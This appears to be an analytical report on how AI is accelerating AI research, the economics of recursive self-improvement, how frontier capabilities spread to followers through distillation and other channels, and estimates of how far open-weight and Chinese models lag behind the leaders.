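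Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning the AI did at least large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5. Anthropic derived the figures from internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

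The share of tasks that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% of tasks had once taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, they would finish the same work in 74% of the original time, working 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if the tasks it leads are the least important.

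Other evidence from inside the company is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers internal data instead. In one test, which asks models to make training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. In another test, models proposed a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of 129 cases. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic selected those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement, and that the company did not separate the effect of AI research from that of more compute and data.

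METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has been sceptical of such evidence. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR added that AI could substantially accelerate research well before automating all of it.

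Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access, including interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models. In November METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR used the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as its baseline, gave an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, according to the newsletter thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September.

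Outsiders could easily have missed the change because, as thezvi notes, one can still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Including the recent internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders also cannot check the reasons for the change, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Anthropic evidently believes it has methods that its rivals lack and could use. Such disclosures are also voluntary, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the information that companies release patchy.

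### When the loop sustains itself

If better models speed up research and research produces better models, progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. Their condition is

r × s × k > 1.

The factor r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. The factor s measures how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and k measures how much more capable models become when algorithms improve. If the product of r, s and k is below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

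Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so the economists set r at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. There k is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

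The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers, but Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, this is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

With these numbers, r × s × k is about 0.56. Suppose a firm hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%. Its algorithms eventually become 10% more efficient, the better models add another 5.6% to research effort, the next round adds 3.2%, and so on, for a total gain of about 23%. The loop more than doubles the effect of the new staff, but the gains level off because each round adds less than the last. METR's finding is compatible with this, since in the same model a loop with a strength of 0.5 would be enough to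 double the pace of progress, though it could not sustain an acceleration by itself.

All three factors are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would weaken the loop. They also think s is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and an average over 16 points would not show such a rise. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r may be below 1. The value of k assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers contradict.

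An experiment at METR suggests that returns to AI research can also fall quickly. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People made slower progress at first, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed, but their returns fell much less.

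### What the loop would do to a leader's advantage

Cunningham and colleagues' condition can also be applied to two rival firms that have the same staff and compute and share nothing with each other, although their model does not include rivals. The leader has better models to help with its research, but it has already made the easier discoveries, so its next improvement is harder to find. If r × s × k is below one, the added difficulty outweighs the help from better models, and the follower gradually catches up. If it is above one, the help outweighs the difficulty, and the gap keeps growing.

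Real firms have unequal resources, and a loop magnifies the difference even when it is too weak to sustain itself. In the example above, a firm with 10% more research effort than its rival ends up with algorithms about 23% more efficient. In a second loop, better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in capability.

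Compute limits how far this can go. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the other 90% going to experiments. A leader might have thousands of automated researchers waiting for the same machines. Scale-dependent innovations would also have to wait for a larger cluster. The economists illustrate the extreme case with

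C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the firm buys more compute. They point out that a firm short of compute might instead look for methods that work in small training runs, and such methods would be easier for a follower to use.

Uneven automation is another limit. Suppose training consists of two processes that each need half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute that process needs, the total would fall only by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other process.

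A leading firm also sells much of what it makes. When it releases a model that is good at research, engineers at other companies get the help that its own staff had some months earlier. The firm's private advantage depends on how long it keeps its newest model to itself. A long delay would preserve more of the advantage, but the firm would give up revenue that pays for its next computing cluster.

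## Why can capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead?

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a network to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, which almost any hobbyist could afford. But cheaper chips and better methods also let the companies with the largest budgets train better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, presents a simple model of what happens when large and small developers benefit from the same progress.

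### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer invests i dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations, b, this money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines the performance, p, that these operations produce:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As both functions rise over time, the access effect makes a given performance cheaper and the performance effect gives every budget a better model.

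*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described the two effects for data instead of compute. Let f(d) be a system's performance after training on d examples, and suppose a better method makes d examples as useful as g(d) examples used to be, where g(d) is larger than d. A developer that still uses d examples now gets f(g(d)), which is higher than f(d). A developer that only wants the old performance can use a smaller number of examples, d′, for which g(d′) = d. A method that helps small developers catch up therefore also helps large ones move ahead, provided both can use it and there is still room for improvement.

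Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor that wants to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. Their example has no numbers, so suppose that a capability requires 1,000 units of effective compute and that efficiency improves tenfold between each date and the next.

| Time | Large investor | Moderate budget | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
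| 0 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

At time 0 nobody has the capability. The large investor reaches it at time 1, the company at time 2 and the individual at time 3. By then the large investor has 500,000 units, still 100 times as many as the individual, and may have found other capabilities that the other two cannot reach.

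The example assumes that each developer's spending stays the same, that all developers get each improvement at the same time, and that they can use only the models they train themselves. The last assumption is false whenever a leader sells access to a model or publishes its parameters, and the capability can then spread much sooner. Changes in spending and differences in when developers get improvements affect how long a follower takes to build an equally good model.

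### How long is the lag?

Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. Both increase their compute by a factor of c each year, and better methods, available to both, raise efficiency by a factor of a. The follower's effective compute then grows by a factor of c × a each year, and it reaches the leader's present level when (c × a)^t = R. This gives

lag = ln(R) / (ln(c) + ln(a)) years.

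The calculations below are illustrations with round numbers, not findings from any of the studies. The value c = 5 is the growth in training compute that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) used for 2010 to 2022. The value a = 3 is the approximate rate of algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

| Situation | Calculation | Lag |
|---|---|---|
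| Leader has 10 times the compute, and both grow | ln(10) / ln(15) | 10 months |
| The same, but the leader's private methods are also 3 times as efficient | ln(30) / ln(15) | 15 months |
| Leader has 100 times the compute, and both grow | ln(100) / ln(15) | 20 months |
| Leader has 10 times the compute, and the follower's compute stays fixed | ln(10) / ln(3) | 25 months |

In the first case the leader always has ten times as much compute as the follower, so it stays ten months ahead indefinitely, while the follower gains every capability the leader develops ten months later. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of R, increasing the leader's compute from 10 to 100 times the follower's adds only another ten months.

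The 25 months in the last row apply only to what the leader can do today. If the leader's compute grows fivefold over the next year, it will have 50 times as much as the follower, and the follower will need ln(50)/ln(3) years, or 43 months, to match the leader's models of that date. Each further year of growth at that rate adds almost 18 months to the lag.

This case is closer to that of a university or a small company. Pilz and colleagues note that investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the large developers. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect such increases to widen the lead in the near term, although nobody can keep multiplying spending forever.

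### Unequal methods and limits on useful performance

A fixed private advantage adds a fixed delay, five months in the example, but an advantage that grows every year would also lengthen the lag every year. Leading developers can afford large research teams, which often find new methods first. Google, Amazon and Meta also design their own chips, which they can probably use for less than outside customers would pay.

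The value of a may also differ between developers that know the same methods, because scale-dependent methods favour those with more compute. Sanderson and colleagues found that these methods reduced performance in their smallest models and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Other methods helped at every size they tested. A shortage of chips would therefore slow a follower but not prevent all improvement.

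There may also be a link between a and c. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a result of investment in compute. If that is right, a slowdown in the leaders' spending could also leave fewer new methods to spread to followers, so the lag might not shrink as much as the formula suggests.

A lead is also worth less once a task has little room for improvement. Programs could recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better model now brings almost no benefit on that task. In such cases the performance effect nearly stops while the access effect continues, and smaller developers' models become about as useful to users as the leaders' models.

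In other markets a small lead remains valuable. A trading firm with a slightly faster system can take the profit before its competitors react, and a lawyer in court only needs a better argument than the other side. Large firms may also earn more from the same improvement. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a 5% increase in user engagement, which is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand. A follower can therefore match the leader's performance without becoming a serious commercial rival.

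### How fast does catching up become cheaper?

The estimate of a threefold annual gain is based mostly on older models and covers only pre-training. A follower may instead need to know how quickly the cost of a capability falls after someone has reached it.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure this directly. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis uses Epoch AI's training-compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several score levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The slope of the line shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell.

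The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed per year, or a halving every 2.9 months. An average weighted toward the levels with better data is nearly 60-fold. The analysis's overall estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the follower has help that the leader lacked. The follower can use existing models to write training data and can adopt those of the leader's methods that have become known. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other laboratories put more effort into a problem once someone has solved it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

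Another, less impressive reason is that, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the first model to reach a given score may have used compute wastefully. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45 on the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute, according to the estimates.

In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two such cases, Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, accounted for most of the result. The critic withdrew that claim after the author removed both models and found that the average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still considered the method unreliable because the rates for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and the training figures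 leave out the higher cost of running reasoning models.

The analysis also compares two models from the same Chinese developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. However, it was slightly more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers, so part of the cost had moved from training to use.

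The author and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the future. The author forecast that by September 2026 a developer could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training compute, and the critic forecast about a thirteenth. Ho and colleagues applied a similar method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and found a median of about tenfold, with a range of 2- to 400-fold. A catch-up rate of 10- to 20-fold a year therefore seems more plausible than threefold, though the evidence is too weak to rule out threefold.

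If the compute needed for a given capability fell 20-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no budget growth would reach the leader's present level in about nine months instead of 25. The lag would still grow if the leader kept increasing its compute fivefold each year, but by about six months a year instead of 18. The leader can slow followers somewhat by restricting access to its models, which prevents them from training on the outputs. Anthropic, for instance, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

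### Do small developers eventually converge with the leaders?

A leader can stay ahead in time while its advantage in performance disappears. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this will happen to language models. They compare two developers, one that always spends $1,000 on a model and one that starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods by 2.8, for both. The loss follows a scaling law,

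L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7,

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the lowest possible loss.

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after a little more than three years, when the leader is using 70 times as much compute as the other developer. After ten years the gap has shrunk to about 0.09, even though the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much. It shrinks because the leader's loss is already so close to 1.7 that it can't fall much further, while the other developer's is still falling. The timing is uncertain. With the smaller exponent from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the gap would keep widening for about ten years.

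The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to run came much closer to the best models at any price. But when the researchers used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to be constant or growing.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that two reasonable measures of the same models can give opposite answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the leader's model errs on 0.1% of steps while the follower's errs on 1%. The leader succeeds 99% of the time and the follower 90%. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, their success rates rise to 99.9% and 99%, so the gap shrinks from nine percentage points to about one.

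A second measure is the length of task each model can complete half the time. At first this is about 690 steps for the leader and 69 for the follower. After the improvement it is about 6,900 and 690, so the gap in steps has grown tenfold. METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind, with task length defined as the time a person takes. People who need short tasks done reliably will hardly notice which model they use, but those who want to hand over a month's work will still prefer the leader's.

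To find a general rule, Fogelson and colleagues let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, and let compute grow by a factor of m a year for the low-budget developer and by a larger factor, n, for the leader. They then ask whether

P(n^t × C₀) − P(m^t × C₀)

approaches zero as t increases. It always does if P has an upper limit, because both developers approach the same limit. If P has no limit, and its growth is reasonably regular, the gap disappears only if P grows more slowly than log log C. This is extremely slow growth. Going from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP increases log log C, in natural logarithms, by only 0.69. If P grows with log C or faster, the leader's advantage keeps increasing.

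The proof is straightforward, but it concerns the distant future and gives no date for convergence. In the researchers' example, the low-budget developer advances at about 55% of the leader's pace, so it takes nine years to achieve what the leader achieves in five. The lag in time therefore keeps growing, even on tests where the scores converge. The gap in scores also usually grows before it shrinks, so the leaders could have a large advantage for many years.

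Convergence also requires some progress in hardware or methods to keep reaching everyone. If leaders kept part of that progress private, small developers would take longer to catch up, but if all shared progress stopped, a developer with a fixed budget would stop improving. Scale-dependent methods do not change the result, since they act like faster growth in the leader's compute. The argument does not apply where only rank matters, as when a government gives a contract to the best model, because even a tiny lead wins.

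Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn by reinforcement learning or from model-written text. They assume that both developers train models to predict the same body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. A leader that can create new training problems may keep finding skills that a small developer's models have never practised.

### The interval before dangerous capabilities spread

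The access effect also applies to dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect most of them, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, to appear first in general-purpose models at the few developers with the most compute. Governments can then concentrate on a small number of companies. Later, many more developers will be able to build such models, and it will be harder to find them all and agree on rules. The time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, which the paper calls a "critical period", is an opportunity to prepare.

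This period is useful only once somebody notices the danger. A developer that does not test a model thoroughly may discover what it can do only after releasing it. If the lag is ten months and discovery takes four, six useful months remain. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the period ends immediately.

A leader could use its lead to test the model and warn governments, which could then restrict access to what people need besides knowledge to cause harm. For biological weapons, this includes laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Leaders could also use their better models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. This will not work against every threat, since even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

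The convergence argument helps explain the difference. Some harms become possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps in making a weapon, and a more capable model elsewhere does not make that model less dangerous. When attackers and defenders compete over computer networks, speed and relative skill still matter, so a leader that helps the defenders may keep them ahead. Fogelson and colleagues add that the danger of wide access depends on how many unsafe systems it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, every additional developer increases the risk, but if many safe systems can contain a few unsafe ones, wide access might even help.

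Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organisation could gain time by investing heavily and reaching dangerous capabilities long before others. By the formula above, ten times as much compute would give it another ten months. But this approach would also create the danger earlier, and they warn that a small group could use its lead to accumulate power.

If the leader in the first example paused for ten months to work on safety and the follower did not, the follower would catch up. A joint pause could prevent this while only a few developers are near the frontier, but better methods and cheaper chips would gradually let others reach the same point.

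The interval may not exist for some specialised models. AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues point out that models that predict how viruses interact with their hosts might also need little compute, and could help someone develop a biological weapon. A small group could build such a model before any large developer had found the danger.

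## How do followers catch up, and how long does it take?

A follower can read a leader's papers, download its parameters if the leader releases them, train on the outputs of its model, or hire people who built it. It can also learn from the product alone that something is possible. Most followers use several of these methods at once, so each one's contribution is hard to determine. A well-documented example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which came out a little over four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

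### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company explained in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training procedure. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

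Rivals therefore knew what to aim for but had to work out the method. DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm, GRPO, which it had published earlier that year. GRPO has a model write several answers to the same problem, scores them, and trains the model to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. In mathematics and programming a computer can check the answers, so this part of the training needs no worked solutions from another company's model. DeepSeek also had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024.

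DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its parameters and a paper on the method. On several benchmarks, R1 passed scores that o1-preview had been the first to pass 130 days (4.3 months) earlier. The lag was short partly because adding reasoning to a good base model took relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, of which 3.3 × 10^24, or about four-fifths, went into its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The estimate for o1 is ten times higher than for R1, but it is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with little further compute.

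The 4.3 months is only R1's lag behind o1-preview. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had released the full o1, and eleven days later it released o3-mini. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, o3-mini scores 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and R1 scores 139, a difference within the margin of error.

Whether DeepSeek also used distillation is disputed. Soon after the release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, although the base model had been trained on web pages that may contain such text. Epoch AI notes that several other laboratories also released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Seeing that reasoning worked probably helped all of them, whatever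 other methods they used.

### Papers, parameters and people

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether any of these channels could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many Chinese firms face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A channel closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

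Published research stops followers from falling further behind, but it does little to help them catch up, because the leading firms use it too.

Capabilities spread fastest through released parameters, but leaders have rarely released theirs. Since 2023 every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and the best of these have been closed. Open-weight models mainly help followers draw on one another's work, and sometimes help American companies draw on Chinese work. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

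People who change jobs take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the French firm Mistral AI, but they also move to the leading labs, especially from universities. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This may be changing. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them are staying in China to work. Nobody seems to have measured how many months a well-chosen hire saves a follower.

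Even a follower that knew everything about a new model on the day of its release would need time to train its own. Epoch AI gives three months as an example, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Followers also have to do much of the research themselves. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't copy everything they need.

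Followers can learn without effort that something is possible, but only if a product reveals it. Users could see that o1 reasoned before it answered, but if a closed model uses a more efficient attention mechanism, users cannot see it and rivals may not learn that it exists.

### What distillation can transfer

Unlike the other channels, distillation mostly helps the follower. DeepSeek used it openly, with R1 as the teacher and models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family as students. Epoch AI reports the results on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA's science questions.

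| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student models kept most of the teacher's ability on MATH, even at small sizes, but lost much more on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student did only a little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times more to reach the same MATH score.

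There is little evidence on how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge. Epoch AI concludes from such cases, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

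This is enough to affect the lag. The formula in the previous section gives a lag of about a year for a 16-fold disadvantage in compute, which is 80,000 Hours' figure for China as a whole. But 80,000 Hours also finds that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind. The difference would be accounted for if followers had a way to reduce the compute they need by a factor of 3.7 that leaders did not. This calculation is rough, since national computing power is a poor measure of what any one company uses for training, but 3.7 is close to the saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation.

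A follower does not need much text to distil a leader's model. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a student model rarely matches its teacher on everything, and training on outputs alone is a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build the problems and checking programs that reinforcement learning requires. The leader can also make distillation harder by hiding its models' reasoning or offering its best model only to selected customers.

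### The distillation allegations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms of service and its ban on access from China. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so individual accounts would not necessarily have looked suspicious.

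In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a larger case involving operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. The US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning about "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese companies. By then, Anthropic had identified further attacks by seven laboratories in China, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

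The Chinese government called the claims "unfounded accusations" and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by the time it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the accusers wanted to "kick away the ladder".

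The two sides partly disagree about rules. Anthropic accepts distillation as a normal method that developers use on their own models, but it objects to secretly distilling a competitor's model. Some followers may not need fraudulent accounts, because they can buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations with a model. Tom's Hardware describes this trade as much harder to stop.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much the practice has helped. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Testing this would require comparing a Chinese model with a version of it trained without Claude's outputs. The accusers have an interest in the conclusion, since Anthropic is a competitor and the committee advocates restrictions. The Chinese firms have an interest in denying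 it.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a Moonshot model's poor results on cyberattack tests as some support for the allegations. The results would make sense if Moonshot had learned from the public versions of American models, which have safeguards that block such requests. But a company that had never used Claude could also do badly if it had not trained its model on similar tasks. The evidence that large-scale collection took place is therefore stronger than the evidence that Chinese progress depends on it.

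### How researchers measure a lag

The simplest method is to choose a score on a benchmark and note when a leader and a follower first reach it:

lag(s) = date the follower first reaches s − date the leader first reaches s.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks applied this method to closed and open-weight models, with thresholds about every five percentage points. If the same two models defined the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair only once. They also left out thresholds that an untested model had probably reached earlier. This left about 110 lags, including the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1.

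A lag can be dated to when a closed model first reaches a score or to when an open model matches it. Suppose closed models first score 50% in January, 60% in March and 70% in April. Open models reach 50% in July and 60% in August, which gives lags of six and five months. In August the lag for 70% is still unknown, because no open model has reached that score. If one does the following April, the lag will be a year.

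The analysts assigned each lag to the date of the follower's model, so R1's lag counts toward January 2025. If they had used the leader's date, the most recent months would have included only short lags, because followers had not yet matched the other models from those months. The gap would then have seemed to shrink even if followers were catching up no faster.

A backward-looking lag of eight months means that today's best open model performs like the best closed model of eight months ago. Open models may take longer than eight months to match today's best closed model, because the leaders may since have made an unusually large advance, or one that is harder to copy. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives this warning about its own estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the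 largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had seen, and the lags of earlier models cannot show how long followers will take to match these two.

Epoch AI uses its general index instead of separate benchmarks. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. By a strict comparison of scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day, and the lag grew by a day each day until a better open model appeared.

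But index scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule gave an average lag of four months, while the strict comparison gave six. The average difference in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore probably at the low end.

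The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and, like Epoch AI, puts all models on a single scale. Each additional 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier.

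### The estimates compared

Other estimates come from news reports, or from summaries that give few details of their methods. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which a later article in the same publication gives as three to six months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organisation's results for cyber capabilities, for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, and for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

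| Source | Comparison | Date or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Open-weight and closed | 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
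| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight and American | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
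| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American, dozens of tests | Late 2026 | About 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Consumer hardware and the frontier | August 2025 | A year or less |

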